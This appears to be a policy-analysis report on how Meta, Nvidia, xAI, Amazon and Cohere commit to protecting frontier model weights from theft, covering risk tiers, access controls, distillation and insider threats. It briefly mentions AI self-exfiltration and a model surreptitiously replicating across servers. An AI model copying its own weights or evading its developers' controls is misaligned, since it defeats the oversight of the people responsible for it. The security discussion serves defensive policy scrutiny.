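The 2025 test for the critical tier was very hard to meet. Meta defined a uniquely enabling model as "an essential controlling factor" and added that the threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Taken literally, a model almost never meets that test once two companies have similar models, because an attacker who can't get one will use the other. Meta could have trained a model that gave terrorists everything they needed and kept it out of the critical tier by arguing that a competitor's model did the same.

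To substantially contribute, a model only has to be "a material factor". Several models can be material factors at once, so a Meta model can now meet this standard even if a competitor's model is equally dangerous. With the lower bar, more models should get stronger protection. Meta kept "uniquely enable" for one of the two ways a model can reach the critical tier, but dropped the sentence about "this particular model".

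According to its change log, Meta replaced "uniquely enable" as the main standard for both the high and the critical tier. This overstates the change for the high tier, where a model already belonged in 2025 if it gave "significant uplift", which is close to the new standard of being a material factor. Meta lowered the bar mainly for the critical tier.

Meta's rating of a model can still depend on which other models already exist. *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum from the week the framework's first version came out, pointed out that Meta compared its models with what people could already do using textbooks, the internet and other AI models. If an equally dangerous model was already available, Meta could release its own. Version 2 partly closes this gap by counting a catastrophe as new if people couldn't bring it about today without general-purpose AI. But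 in the experiments that measure how much a model helps, the control group may still use existing AI models, so a dangerous model might show no advantage.

For weight security, the comparison makes sense if anyone can download the other model, because a thief would gain little by stealing Meta's. It makes much less sense if another company controls access to that model with filters and account bans. Someone who stole Meta's weights could use them without those restrictions, so they would gain from the theft even if the two models were equally capable.

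### From stopping to developing with mitigations

Meta's old "stop" label for the critical tier meant something closer to a pause, so the new label is less of a reversal than it sounds. In 2025, if a model appeared to uniquely enable a threat scenario, Meta would halt development and investigate whether other obstacles still stood between that scenario and the catastrophe. If it found some, it would add them to the framework as new scenarios and rate the model again, possibly lower. If it found none, it would not develop the model further until it had identified adequate mitigations.

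In the text of version 2, Meta promises to continue development only if its risk assessments are complete and it has defined, implemented and validated safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. This is stricter in one respect than in 2025, when Meta only had to identify the safeguards. In the table of tiers, however, Meta allows development if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", a phrase it doesn't define.

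If the text of the 2026 version takes precedence over its table, Meta must still halt training of a critical model until the safeguards are ready, but it no longer says so outright. The 2025 version stated that if a model reached the critical threshold and Meta couldn't mitigate the risk, "we will stop development and implement the measures" in the table. The 2026 version keeps almost the same sentence but drops the promise to stop. METR used the 2025 text when it counted Meta among the companies with conditions for halting development. The 2026 text still contains such a condition, but a team under pressure to finish a model could cite the table and keep training.

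The forum post also argued that Meta could easily avoid having to stop. The critical tier covered only risks that Meta couldn't mitigate "in the proposed deployment context", so Meta could propose a narrower deployment, or point to safeguards so heavy that they would make the model nearly useless. This still works for the second route into the critical tier, which covers models that uniquely enable a scenario, but not for the new route, which depends on the danger during development, whatever Meta plans to do with the model afterwards. The new route is the most useful change in version 2 for preventing theft, since weights can leak throughout development.

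The high tier's label changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", but the tier itself changed less. The old label already came with an instruction to reduce the risk to moderate, the tier for release. The new label makes that path explicit.

At both tiers, as at Microsoft, the safeguards that would lower a model's rating may do nothing to prevent theft of its weights. For biology, Meta relies largely on refusals. To illustrate its standard, Meta requires a model to refuse or answer safely at least 80 percent of the time on BioTIER, a test of questions whose answers could help someone develop a biological weapon, and at least 40 percent of the time when testers use tricks to get around the refusals. Meta has no comparable figure for weight security, such as how many people may copy a file or how long its defenses must hold against a mock intruder.

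### Whether critical models get better protection than high ones

In version 2, Meta's wording is weaker for critical models, the most dangerous, than for high models. For a high model, Meta promises heightened access controls "and security protections" to prevent tampering and exfiltration, with no exceptions. For a critical model, it doesn't separately mention security protections, and it promises heightened access controls to prevent the same two things only "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". Meta may therefore leave out a measure that costs too much.

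The critical tier already had the qualifier in 2025, but it was still the stricter tier because it limited access to "a small number of experts", which is clearly a smaller group than "a core research team". Meta removed that limit in the rewrite but kept the qualifier.

The first half of the qualifier is easy to defend because nobody knows how to make theft impossible, and Microsoft makes a similar admission about its own critical tier. "Commercially practicable" is harder to accept because it excuses Meta from taking measures that it knows would work but finds too expensive. Most of the harm from a theft would fall on people outside Meta, so a precaution that isn't worth its price to the company could still be worth it to the world.

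Meta could also argue that the tiers are cumulative, since a critical model will nearly always meet the definition of a high one too. It would then receive everything the high tier requires plus the executives' oversight. Meta may well intend this, but the document doesn't say so.

The explanation below the table is stricter than the table. Meta writes there that the security measures required for a critical model include "strictly scoping down access to model weights", and that such measures are "functionally incompatible with continued active development" because development needs a broader team to interact with the model.

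Strict access limits make it hard to develop a model, because researchers have to run it, find out where it fails, adjust its training and build tools around it, and a large project needs more than a handful of people for this. Meta's 2025 policy resolved the conflict by requiring development to stop, since a few experts can look after a model that nobody is training. Version 2 lets Meta continue developing a critical model once it has validated its safeguards, but by its own account Meta can't restrict access strictly while it does so. The weights would depend on heightened controls of unknown strength while many employees work with the model. If the validated safeguards consisted mostly of training the model to refuse harmful requests, a disgruntled team member could steal a model capable of helping someone build a weapon.

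Meta is only partly right that the two are incompatible, because a person can work with a model without being able to copy its weights. Meta could have promised to let only a few people copy a critical model's weights, while a larger team worked with the model through the kind of copy-resistant software that RAND lists at SL3. Some research needs deeper access, but version 2 treats all access to the model alike.

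The critical tier is stricter than the high tier about timing and supervision. Meta needs safeguards before it further develops a critical-risk model, but only before it deploys a high-risk one. The published text gives no good reason to think that a critical-risk model's weights would be harder to steal than a high-risk model's.

### The baseline and the missing attacker

Apart from the tiers, Meta says that it maintains processes to ensure that its weight security meets "a baseline of controls" against exfiltration and tampering, but it doesn't describe the controls. The baseline applies to "Frontier AI models we release", which leaves doubt about unreleased models. It covers closed models too, because Meta can release a model in its apps without publishing the weights. If Meta intends to release a model, it probably protects the weights from the start, because controls that began on release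 day would come too late. But a model that Meta trained and then shelved would be outside the literal wording, even though the Seoul commitments are about unreleased weights. Microsoft's baseline is equally vague but applies to every model it screens.

The baseline should protect against "internal and external threat actors", which covers every kind of attacker. Meta distinguishes states from other groups, and skilled people from unskilled ones, only when it considers who might use a model to cause harm, not who might steal one. Because Meta doesn't specify which attackers each tier should stop, its tiers don't correspond to any of RAND's levels, whereas Microsoft's high tier comes close to SL3.

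The same gap affects how Meta tests its safeguards. For a closed model, it assumes an adversary who is skilled at getting forbidden answers but can only send requests through the API. It considers retraining by adversaries only when it plans to publish the weights or offer fine-tuning as a service. But someone who steals a closed model's weights can retrain it too. Meta says that for models it won't release openly, it will take into account the security measures that prevent unauthorised access. This is reasonable if those measures are strong, but the safeguard assessment can't show that they are, because it assumes the weights are secure.

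An AI system that found a weakness in Meta's security could copy its own weights to an outside computer. Meta lists this "self-exfiltration" among the emerging dangers that need more research, so it has not yet set a threshold for it.

The framework is also unclear about when the stronger controls start. Meta says a model's rating determines what security must be in place before Meta can consider deploying the model. If the controls are required only then, Meta, like Microsoft, might keep a dangerous model for months with only the baseline. But the instruction at both upper tiers is to "initiate protocols", which suggests that work begins as soon as the executives assign the rating.

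Meta has a better process for assessing cyberattack risk. It first gives the model simple hacking exercises. If the model's chance of solving them within ten attempts reaches 75 percent in any category, Meta provisionally rates it high until harder tests are complete. If that rating also triggers the heightened controls, the weights get tighter protection before the final result, though Meta mentions only that it will hold back deployment. It describes no provisional rating for biology, where a leak could be at least as harmful.

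Meta promises to include an overview of its weight security in the report that accompanies each frontier release. The first such report, the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, rated the remaining risks of deploying Muse Spark as acceptable.

### The example model at Meta

The example model closely matches the first biological outcome on Meta's list, the spread of known "medium-impact" weapons to people of low or moderate skill. An undergraduate science education probably counts as moderate skill, and a model that materially helps such a person is by definition a material factor. Meta may also consider other obstacles, such as access to a laboratory or restricted materials, and could lower the rating if it thought these would stop most attackers. Otherwise Meta would rate the model at least high. It would then have to tighten access to the weights and protect them against theft, and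 it couldn't deploy the model until it had reduced the risk to moderate.

The example model might even be critical. For chemical and biological risks, Meta defines the critical tier partly by whether a model could meaningfully contribute to a threat scenario before full deployment, "including scenarios involving weight exfiltration". A terrorist group could use a stolen copy even if Meta never deployed the model. On this reading, the example model is critical, and so is almost every other model that would otherwise be high for biology, since someone could steal any of them, which would leave the high tier nearly empty.

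Meta could avoid this by also considering how likely theft is. A well-guarded model would then keep its high rating. But Meta's existing security would then help determine how much security the model needs, and the rating would no longer describe the model before safeguards. The first reading fits the text better, though under it, counting the danger of theft oddly moves the example model from a tier that requires protection without qualification to one that requires it only as far as is commercially practicable.

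Under the 2025 version, Meta would have rated the model high because it would have provided significant uplift. Meta would then have kept it from release and limited access to a core research team. Under version 2, Meta may well take the model more seriously, but outsiders can predict less about who could still access the weights.

### Nvidia's "essential personnel"

Four Nvidia employees wrote the company's framework, *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025), which applies from August 2025. They noted that Nvidia was not developing any frontier models at the time, so the framework describes what the company would do if it had one. If a model "shows capabilities of frontier AI models" before deployment, Nvidia will "initially restrict access to model weights to essential personnel" and ensure that "rigorous security protocols" are in place. A footnote to this commitment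 cites an earlier edition of METR's comparison of other companies' policies.

When Nvidia would restrict access depends on what "capabilities of frontier AI models" means. Simkin and colleagues define a frontier model as a general-purpose model that exceeds the most advanced existing ones. If that definition applies, Nvidia would restrict access because a model is ahead of the field, whether or not it is dangerous, and the example model would get no special protection if a competitor already had something as good. The phrase could also refer to the hazards they associate with frontier models, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, in which case the example model would qualify. The second reading is more plausible because the sentence appears in a passage about finding large-scale risks before release. Simkin and colleagues mention a benchmark of hazardous knowledge that could be used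 to identify such a model, but they don't set a score at which the restriction begins.

The rest of the sentence is equally vague. Nvidia doesn't say how many people are essential, what jobs they do or who chooses them. "Initially" implies that the restriction is temporary, but Nvidia gives no condition for lifting it. It also gives no example of a rigorous security protocol.

The framework's more detailed requirements concern approval. Nvidia scores each model from 1 to 5 on its intended use, its capabilities and how independently it operates, then uses the highest of the three scores. A frontier model scores 5, so it needs a detailed risk assessment and approval from an independent committee, such as Nvidia's AI ethics committee. This is a meaningful check on the product as a whole, but the framework does not require the committee to look at weight security. Simkin and colleagues leave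 the choice of controls to engineering teams because Nvidia's models are too varied for a fixed list.

A team can also lower a model's score from 5 to 4 by testing it for one well-defined use and using technical controls to prevent any other. A business unit leader can then approve the model without the committee. This makes sense for a product that stays under Nvidia's control, but it doesn't make stolen weights any less dangerous, because a thief could remove the restriction and recover the general-purpose model.

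Nvidia plans to limit how freely people can fine-tune frontier models in NeMo Customizer, its software for adapting models, so that users can't easily train them on dangerous tasks or weaken their refusals. The limit applies only inside that software, so anyone with a copy of the weights could avoid it by using a different program. As a last resort, Nvidia would withdraw a dangerous model from the market or delete it, but neither step would affect a stolen copy.

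Simkin and colleagues also mention "mechanisms to pause development when necessary", and METR counts Nvidia among the companies with conditions for halting development. But Simkin and colleagues don't connect a pause to weak security, so Nvidia has not committed to stop training the example model if too many people can access its weights.

The commitment may soon matter more than it did in August 2025. Nvidia (2026) describes Nemotron 3 Ultra, an open-weight model it released in June 2026, as "frontier-scale". That term is looser than the framework's definition, since a frontier-scale model need not exceed every other model. Nvidia has also formed a coalition with other AI developers to build open frontier models. If one of these models met the definition, the restriction to essential personnel would apply, but probably only until Nvidia published the weights.

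## xAI: one security goal for all its models

xAI, the company led by Elon Musk that develops the Grok models, doesn't tie the protection of weights to how dangerous a model is. Under xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in force since 30 June 2026, the same security passage applies to every frontier model. It consists of a Security Goal, which names the attackers xAI wants to defend against, and a short list of controls. In 2025 xAI had made a bolder statement, that its security could already stop any motivated thief who wasn't working for a state.

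The June version came out after xAI's merger with SpaceX and appears to be the latest. xAI now also calls itself SpaceXAI, which, according to its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), is only another business name for XAI LLC, the company that issued the framework. The commitments should therefore carry over to models released under the new name.

### The Security Goal and the controls

xAI promises to maintain "a documented Security Goal that identifies the threat actors" its defences are designed for, and to review it at least once a year. The term comes from the EU's code of practice for AI developers. The attackers include "sophisticated non-state actors, insider threats, state-sponsored actors and other foreseeable actors". Microsoft names only criminals and insiders for its high tier, so xAI's list is longer, and the mention of states takes it into the territory of RAND's SL4 and SL5.

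The framework contains only this outline of the Goal, so outsiders can't tell how strong an attacker xAI has in mind. "State-sponsored" could mean a few hired hackers or a leading intelligence agency with a year to work on the theft, and defending against the agency would cost far more. The outline also doesn't mention theft by AI systems, though the "other foreseeable actors" could perhaps include a model that might "surreptitiously replicate across servers", which xAI discusses as speculation elsewhere in the framework.

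xAI states that it "has implemented appropriate information security standards" based on the third revision of NIST SP 800-171, a list of security requirements for organisations that hold sensitive government information. It cites SOC 2 Type II evaluations as support. The measures it names for weights are encryption, role-based access and real-time monitoring for unauthorised transfers. xAI could skip some of NIST's requirements and still accurately describe its standards as "based on" them. It also doesn't identify the auditor or say whether the SOC 2 evaluations covered the machines that hold the weights.

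These controls would help against ordinary criminals and careless employees. They seem weak against a state, since xAI doesn't mention the limits on outgoing data or the isolated networks that RAND adds at SL4 and SL5. xAI may have both, since its list isn't exhaustive. Restricting access by role also doesn't tell us how many people share a role.

The monitoring's usefulness depends on its speed. xAI describes Grok 4.6 as part of a "1.5T-scale" family, which presumably means about 1.5 trillion weights. At one or two bytes each, they would take up 1.5 to 3 terabytes, and a thief with a ten-gigabit-per-second connection could copy them in 20 to 40 minutes. An alert read the next morning would be too late. The monitoring has to block suspicious transfers automatically, or the connection has to be slow enough for people to react. xAI says the monitoring is meant "to prevent unauthorized transfer",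 which suggests blocking, but it gives no details.

### How a claim became a goal

The aim of stopping a "motivated non-state actor" dates from xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* of February 2025. xAI wrote that it intended to implement security standards "sufficient to prevent Grok from being stolen by a motivated non-state actor". The draft used "Grok" only for future systems "not currently in development". Going by training dates that xAI published later, this excluded Grok 3 and Grok 4, which began training around September 2024. The first listed model to start training after the draft was Grok 4.1, in about May 2025. xAI also issued another edition of the draft, with changes elsewhere but the same security sentence, word for word.

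xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of 20 August 2025 states that the company "has implemented" standards sufficient to keep such an actor from stealing its "critical model information". Previously, xAI had only stated an intention, and only for future models. The new claim also covered models it already had. "Critical model information" is vaguer than "Grok". It must include the weights, but it is unclear whether it includes the code that trains them. xAI named no measure that would protect the weights from theft.

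xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated 30 December and written partly to satisfy a new Californian law, repeated the claim. It added the three measures that are still in the current text: encryption, access by role and monitoring of transfers.

In June 2026 xAI dropped the phrase "motivated non-state actor" and the word "sufficient". It now commits to less, even though the Goal covers states as well. If a criminal gang had stolen Grok's weights in January 2026, the theft would have shown that xAI's claim was false. After such a theft today, every sentence in the security passage could still be true, as long as xAI had a document that lists criminal gangs, defences designed with them in mind, and the controls it describes.

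The change has some merit. A company shouldn't claim that it would stop every criminal group if it can't show this, and even RAND hedges its definitions. But xAI could have replaced the claim with a more modest one that outsiders could still hold it to, such as that a hired team of a certain size had tried to steal the weights for three months and failed.

### The dispute over the 2025 claim

About two weeks after the August version appeared, the newsletter AI Lab Watch called the security claim "not credible" in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. It argued partly that few technology companies could stop every motivated non-state attacker, and that even Google doesn't claim to. Read literally, xAI's claim covered everyone in RAND's first three classes, including crime syndicates, well-funded terrorists and disgruntled employees. Magic had promised something similar only once its models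 proved dangerous, while xAI said it already had this level of security and gave no reasons.

AI Lab Watch also pointed to two incidents. On the day xAI published the claim, the press reported that the company had accidentally made hundreds of thousands of Grok conversations public. A week later, Musk alleged that an engineer had downloaded xAI's entire code repository.

The exposed conversations show carelessness with users' data, but they are weak evidence about the security of the weights, which xAI would keep on different systems behind different controls. The alleged download is more serious and makes the claim harder to believe, though it doesn't disprove it. AI Lab Watch reasoned that a determined outsider can bribe or threaten an employee, so a company that is highly vulnerable to its own staff is also vulnerable to many outsiders. This is a fair point, but many engineers need the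 code for their daily work and far fewer need to copy the weights, so xAI may have guarded the weights much better than the code. The date of Musk's statement also doesn't show whether the download came before or after xAI finished putting its standards in place.

The stronger objection is that xAI gave no support for the claim. AI Lab Watch suggested ways xAI could have backed it up without helping thieves. The company could have let an auditor review its security and comment publicly, published the results of break-in tests with the sensitive parts removed, or at least outlined why it believed the claim.

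xAI hadn't replied when AI Lab Watch reposted its criticism a week after first publishing it, and neither later version of the framework addresses it. The later versions do go some way towards what the critic asked for, since xAI named three controls in December and mentioned SOC 2 evaluations in June. It still hasn't published any test results or an auditor's opinion on whether a criminal group could get the weights.

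The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, has since moved xAI from fourth place to seventh and given it a failing grade. The grade covers much more than security, so it's only weak evidence of how well xAI protects its weights.

### The example model at xAI

xAI has already had a model that closely resembles the example model. In the original model card for Grok 4, which AI Lab Watch quotes, xAI reported on tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. Without safeguards, Grok 4 posed "a plausible risk of assisting a non-expert" in making a chemical or biological weapon, much like other leading models of the time. xAI removed the passage a day or two later without announcing the change. The critic didn't know why, and the removal doesn't show that the finding was wrong.

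Under the June 2026 version, a finding like this would not by itself change how xAI protects a model's weights. xAI would analyse the risk, estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, and review "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category". It doesn't define these tiers or attach any security measures to them. Its main safeguards against weapons are training the model and giving it standing instructions to refuse, and filtering what users ask, all of which someone who stole the weights could remove.

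xAI could still decide that the example model's weights need better protection before training continues. It will now proceed with the development, release or use of a model only if it finds the risks acceptable, taking into account whether the safeguards are "proportionate to the level of risk". In 2025, xAI had set conditions for deploying a model, but none for halting its development.

However, it doesn't have to. The responses it lists are to limit which customers get which features and to repeat the assessment. It also describes the evaluations as a step before "the wider deployment" of a model, but the example model could already be stolen from xAI's servers before its release.

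The 2025 versions contained a numerical test for this kind of danger, but it didn't measure how dangerous a stolen model would be. xAI would accept a model for deployment if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, so the example model could pass by refusing. The June version drops the number and doesn't replace it with a test of the model without safeguards that would trigger security measures.

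xAI's plan for incidents wouldn't help much after a theft either. It may close the accounts of people who misuse its systems, shut a system down temporarily and study what went wrong. None of this would affect a stolen copy. Calling the police might do some good, and in the February 2025 draft xAI promised to notify law enforcement immediately if it learned of an imminent threat. In August it softened this to "may", and its current list of steps mentions only the incident reports that the law requires.

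### One high standard or rising tiers

xAI gives no reason for applying one standard to all its frontier models, but there is a good case for doing so. A high standard would already protect the weights while testing was still under way. Testers can also miss an ability that someone else discovers a year later, perhaps by connecting the model to better tools. If thieves took the weights in the meantime, a higher rating would come too late. And a developer can't replace its hardware and retrain its staff in the week after a worrying result. With one high standard from the start of training, none of this matters as much.

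A single standard would also avoid the arguments about ratings that arise at Microsoft and Meta. Nobody would need to decide whether the example model should be rated high or critical, or whether its refusals should count.

The main argument for tiers is that tight access controls slow research. They are hard to justify for a model that could do little harm if stolen, let alone for the older Grok models whose weights xAI itself publishes. Google DeepMind (2025) says it designed its framework "to address risks in proportion to their severity", with the strictest measures for the most critical threats. A company that must apply one standard to all its models will also be tempted to choose one that suits the least dangerous, which would leave the most dangerous underprotected.

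A developer can have both by setting a strong minimum level of security for every model in training and adding protections when tests show particular dangers. Google DeepMind says it applies security measures before a model reaches any of its thresholds, and in April 2026 it added another kind of capability level in some areas.

The argument for a single standard only works if the standard is high, and outsiders cannot check whether xAI's is because xAI has not published the Goal. xAI only has to reconsider the standard at its yearly review, and its models change faster than that. It released Grok 4.6, which it called its most capable model to date, six weeks after the framework took effect. The model card has chapters on subjects from coding to mental health but none on weight security. That fits the description of the cards on xAI's *Trust & Safety* page, which mentions capabilities, limitations,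 safety evaluations and intended use. Meta, by comparison, has promised an overview of weight security with each frontier release.

### Copying a model through its answers

Since August 2025, xAI's security passage has also covered distillation, a way of copying a model without access to its weights. Someone asks the model a very large number of questions, collects what it writes, and trains another model to produce similar text. The most valuable material is the reasoning trace, the step-by-step working that many recent models write out before they answer, because it shows the new model how to reach an answer.

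xAI says it takes measures against "large-scale extraction and distillation of reasoning traces" in order to prevent the "unauthorized proliferation" of advanced AI. Citing a paper on DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, it argues that the method quickly reproduces advanced abilities with far less computing power than the original model took. This is why it counts distillation as a security matter. From xAI's point of view the result resembles a theft, because a rival gets much of what xAI paid to develop, and the new model runs outside xAI's control.

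xAI uses the same basic technique on its own models. According to the Grok 4.6 model card, Grok 4.5 generated worked examples in science, software engineering and office work, and xAI trained Grok 4.6 on them after screening out problematic ones. Grok 4.6 then did better than its predecessor on a test of programming tasks, with 69.9 percent against 66.7 at the same effort setting. xAI also gave it other data and further kinds of training, so the examples can't take all the credit, but a developer evidently finds such material worth collecting.

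None of the controls for weights prevent distillation. Encryption protects a file, role-based access limits which employees can open it, and monitoring detects terabytes of data leaving the company, but distillation uses text that the company deliberately sends to its customers. To stop it, a developer has to make the text less useful or harder to collect in bulk. It could show users only a summary of the reasoning, limit how much each customer can ask, or look for groups of accounts that send suspiciously systematic questions. xAI doesn't say which measures it uses. All of them can also inconvenience honest customers, who want to see the reasoning too and sometimes ask many questions.

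Distillation still poses a less direct weapons risk than theft. A thief gets everything in the weights, including knowledge the model normally refuses to share. Someone who distils a model gets only its outputs, so working refusals and filters keep most of the dangerous material out of the training data. The new model may still pick up general scientific skill, and its owner can leave out the safeguards. But the owner also needs computers and people who can train a model, so a rival company or a government is a more likely culprit than a terrorist group.

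The example model is unreleased, so outsiders can't query it. While it stayed unreleased, only employees or testers with access could distill it, and the main danwould be someone copying the weights. If xAI released it, distillation could become the greater risk from a rival that wants its general abilities, because buying answers through the API would be easier than breaking in to copy the weights.

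## Amazon, Cohere, Naver and others: general security practice, or no commitment on weights

Amazon and Cohere mostly describe security built to protect ordinary business data. Amazon protects its own AI models with many of the same controls it uses for government, healthcare and finance customers of its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). It promises further protection once a model becomes dangerous, but doesn't say what that will be. Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses, has no extra level of security for dangerous models. Naver doesn't mention weights in its framework, and eight other Seoul signatories had no comparable framework by December 2025.

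### One threshold per danger at Amazon

Amazon published its *Frontier Model Safety Framework* in February 2025. It covers three dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, and the full automation of AI research. Each has a single "Critical Capability Threshold", whereas Microsoft has four ratings for each danger and Meta has three tiers.

A model meets Amazon's threshold for weapons if its expert-level, interactive instruction would enable a non-expert to "reliably produce and deploy" one. The help must also go materially beyond what public research and other tools already offer. The example model's user, who has undergraduate science training, probably counts as a non-expert, but "reliably" is harder to interpret. If the model raised that person's chance of making a working weapon from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, Microsoft would probably consider this meaningful help and rate the model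 high. Amazon could reasonably decide that a 1 in 10 chance isn't reliable, and the model would then get no additional security. Amazon could have covered such models with a middle tier.

Amazon tests models during training and before deployment. It uses a "maximal capability evaluation" to try to find the most a model can do, and a separate "safeguards evaluation" to check whether the protections are good enough. Separating them should prevent a model's refusals from hiding a dangerous ability.

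If the example model crossed the threshold, the testers would report it to the senior vice president in charge of the model, the Chief Security Officer and the company's lawyers. Amazon would then apply "Security Measures" to keep unauthorised people away from the weights. The commitment takes effect "upon determining" that a model has crossed the threshold, which is clearer than Microsoft's or Meta's wording on timing. But Amazon sets no deadline for putting the measures in place, except that senior leaders must approve them before deployment.

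Amazon defines the Security Measures only by their purpose. It comes closest to describing them in an appendix on its current security, which it calls "the baseline for more advanced security approaches being designed and developed". At least some of the additional protection was therefore still unfinished in February 2025, though it should be ready by the time Amazon expects its models to reach the thresholds. The quoted description also suggests that Amazon doubted whether its existing controls would be enough for a dangerous model.

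Nine months later, Amazon responded to a questionnaire for a voluntary G7 reporting scheme, which covered how it limits access to unreleased weights, how often it reviews its security measures, and whether it has a programme to detect insider threats. Amazon's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers all of these questions with one general sentence about the company's security and a reference back to the framework. Amazon had promised to revisit the framework at least once a year, but it doesn't appear to have published a new edition.

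The missing details may soon matter because Amazon is cutting back several Nova models to concentrate on a new frontier-model effort, according to eWEEK's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life* (2026), which cites Business Insider.

### What Amazon already does

Amazon describes its existing controls in much more detail than Microsoft, Meta or xAI. These are the most relevant to weights:

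| Control | How it works | Who might still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Nitro servers | Separate hardware takes over most of the work of dividing a server among users, and nobody can log in to it, including Amazon's staff | Someone with permission to run programs on the server |
| AES-256 encryption with managed keys | Amazon encrypts stored model data, including copies saved during training, and a separate service guards the keys | Someone for whom the service unlocks the data |
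| Hardware tokens | Staff need a physical device and a company-managed computer to log in | An employee who has both |
| Permission groups | Only members can reach a model's systems or data | A member |
| Two-person rules | A second person must take part in code changes and "more sensitive operations" | Two people working together, or one person if copying weights doesn't count as sensitive |
| Separation of duties | Data-centre staff can't reach the software, and engineers have privileged access only to services they build or run | The model's own engineers |

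The managed keys protect the data better than encryption alone. Amazon encrypts the data with one key and uses its Key Management Service to protect that key. The service runs on hardware certified under a US government standard, and it unlocks data only for people and programs with the right permissions. Someone who stole a disk from a data centre couldn't read the data on it, because the service needed to unlock it would still be inside Amazon.

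Nitro addresses a different risk, theft by the cloud operator. On many cloud systems, an administrator with enough access to the underlying software could read a customer's data while it is unencrypted in a running program. Amazon moved that software's functions onto hardware that its own administrators can't access, and outside firms have reviewed the design. This should prevent an AWS technician from reading a model's weights from a running server.

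As the last column of the table shows, these controls protect much less against people who work on the model. A researcher in the right permission group has a token, a company laptop and a legitimate reason to load the weights. Amazon partly guards against such a person by checking employees' backgrounds, watching for unusual access to sensitive resources, and logging the network traffic of the accounts in which it develops frontier models. These logs should reveal a transfer of several terabytes to an unexpected destination. But Amazon doesn't say that it would automatically block such a transfer or prevent one person from starting it alone.

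Amazon also doesn't make clear where copies of the weights may go. It says it encrypts "any local, temporary copies of model data" that staff use for experiments and tests. "Local" could mean a disk attached to a server, which would be ordinary practice, but if it includes a researcher's laptop, Amazon falls short of RAND's SL2, which keeps weights off employees' own machines.

### Why withholding a model doesn't prevent its theft

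Amazon's only stated consequence for inadequate safeguards is that it won't deploy the model, which does little about people who would steal it.

Suppose Amazon finds, three-quarters of the way through training, that the example model has crossed the weapons threshold, and it postpones the release by six months. The weights are already in storage, along with checkpoints, the copies that developers save at intervals so that a crash doesn't destroy weeks of work. The recent checkpoints are nearly as capable as the finished model. During the delay, the team keeps loading the weights to train better refusals and test new filters. Training may also continue, producing more checkpoints worth stealing. A thief who broke in during the fifth month would then get a more capable model than one who broke in on the day of the decision.

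Withholding the model still has some benefit. A company that serves a model to customers has to put its weights on many machines, often in several countries, and each is another possible target. An unreleased model has fewer copies in fewer places. Outsiders also can't probe the service for weaknesses or distil the model from its answers. These benefits keep the risk of theft from growing, but they don't make the existing copies any safer.

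To make the copies of the model's weights safer, Amazon would have to act on the copies directly. It could delete old checkpoints, remove most of the team from the permission group, move the remaining files to a network with a very slow connection to the outside, or pause training until all this was finished. Amazon may intend some of these as Security Measures, but a promise to withhold the model doesn't require any of them.

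Amazon could end the delay with safeguards that don't stop a thief, a weakness its test shares with Microsoft's and Meta's. Amazon will deploy the model once its safety and security measures "appropriately mitigate the risks", and its example is preventing malicious people from reliably getting the dangerous ability out of the model. Amazon might then copy the weights to many more servers without having secured them any better. Since the safeguards evaluation is supposed to consider both safety and security measures, Amazon could avoid this by requiring weight security to pass separately.

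### The case for relying on a cloud provider

Amazon has good reasons to build on its existing security. The controls apply from the first checkpoint, so the example model would have had them for months before anyone tested its knowledge of biology. At Magic, the promised measures begin only after evidence of danger. Amazon has also used its controls for years, and attackers test them constantly. The company reports that its automated defences detect and mitigate millions of threats a day. Weaknesses are therefore more likely to surface than in a system that a young company built last year for a single model.

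Amazon also has a strong commercial reason to maintain these controls, whatever it promises about AI. If criminals broke through the isolation between AWS customers, Amazon could lose the trust of governments and banks, which is worth far more to it than one language model. A smaller developer that promised SL3 might still need a long time to build the controls Amazon already runs.

Amazon doesn't say which attackers it expects these measures to stop. It says it tracks dozens of advanced hacking groups, and it plans to study how such groups try to get around the security of AI models. It evidently takes capable attackers seriously, but it doesn't commit to withstanding any of them. Outsiders can't tell whether Amazon thinks its baseline would stop a crime syndicate, or what it would consider a failure.

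Amazon's record as a cloud provider is also only partly relevant. AWS has to protect customers from outsiders, from one another and from its own operators, and its controls seem well suited to all three. But the people most able to steal an Amazon model are those who build it, and they are authorised users whom these controls are designed to let in.

A second problem is that Amazon sets no standard for its additional measures. If the example model crossed the threshold next month, Amazon could keep its promise by adding one more layer of logging. Given its existing practice, the company would probably do far more, but the commitment wouldn't require it. Amazon could make the commitment much stronger by adding one sentence, for example that no single employee can copy the weights of a model above the threshold and that it will hire a team to test this.

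### Cohere's controls and its doubts about catastrophic risk

Cohere (2025) published version 1.0 of its *Secure AI Frontier Model Framework* in February 2025. It applies the same core controls across the company, including monitoring of its networks and employees' devices, multifactor authentication, role-based access, security reviews of its products, penetration tests, and payments to outsiders who report flaws. It also uses just-in-time access, which gives employees temporary permission when a task requires it.

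Only one phrase in Cohere's list is specifically about weights: "internal access to unreleased model weights is even more strenuously restricted". Cohere therefore gives weights more protection than ordinary company data, but it doesn't say how many people have access or what they can do with it. It names "insider threats" among the dangers, along with malware and phishing, but doesn't otherwise distinguish between types of attacker, such as an individual hacker and an intelligence service.

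Cohere aligns its security programme with SOC 2 Type II. In *Industry-leading AI security and data protection*, it claims compliance for its API platform and says it commissions outside audits and penetration tests every year. It doesn't claim compliance there for the systems on which it trains its models.

Unlike Amazon, Cohere has no capability threshold, arguing that studies of catastrophic risk are methodologically immature. It says research on biological weapons, for instance, tends to measure whether a model provides information and ignores the other steps that lead to an attack. It adds that this research fails to compare models systematically with other sources such as the internet. Cohere prefers to focus on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today", such as discriminatory hiring summaries, insecure code and child abuse material.

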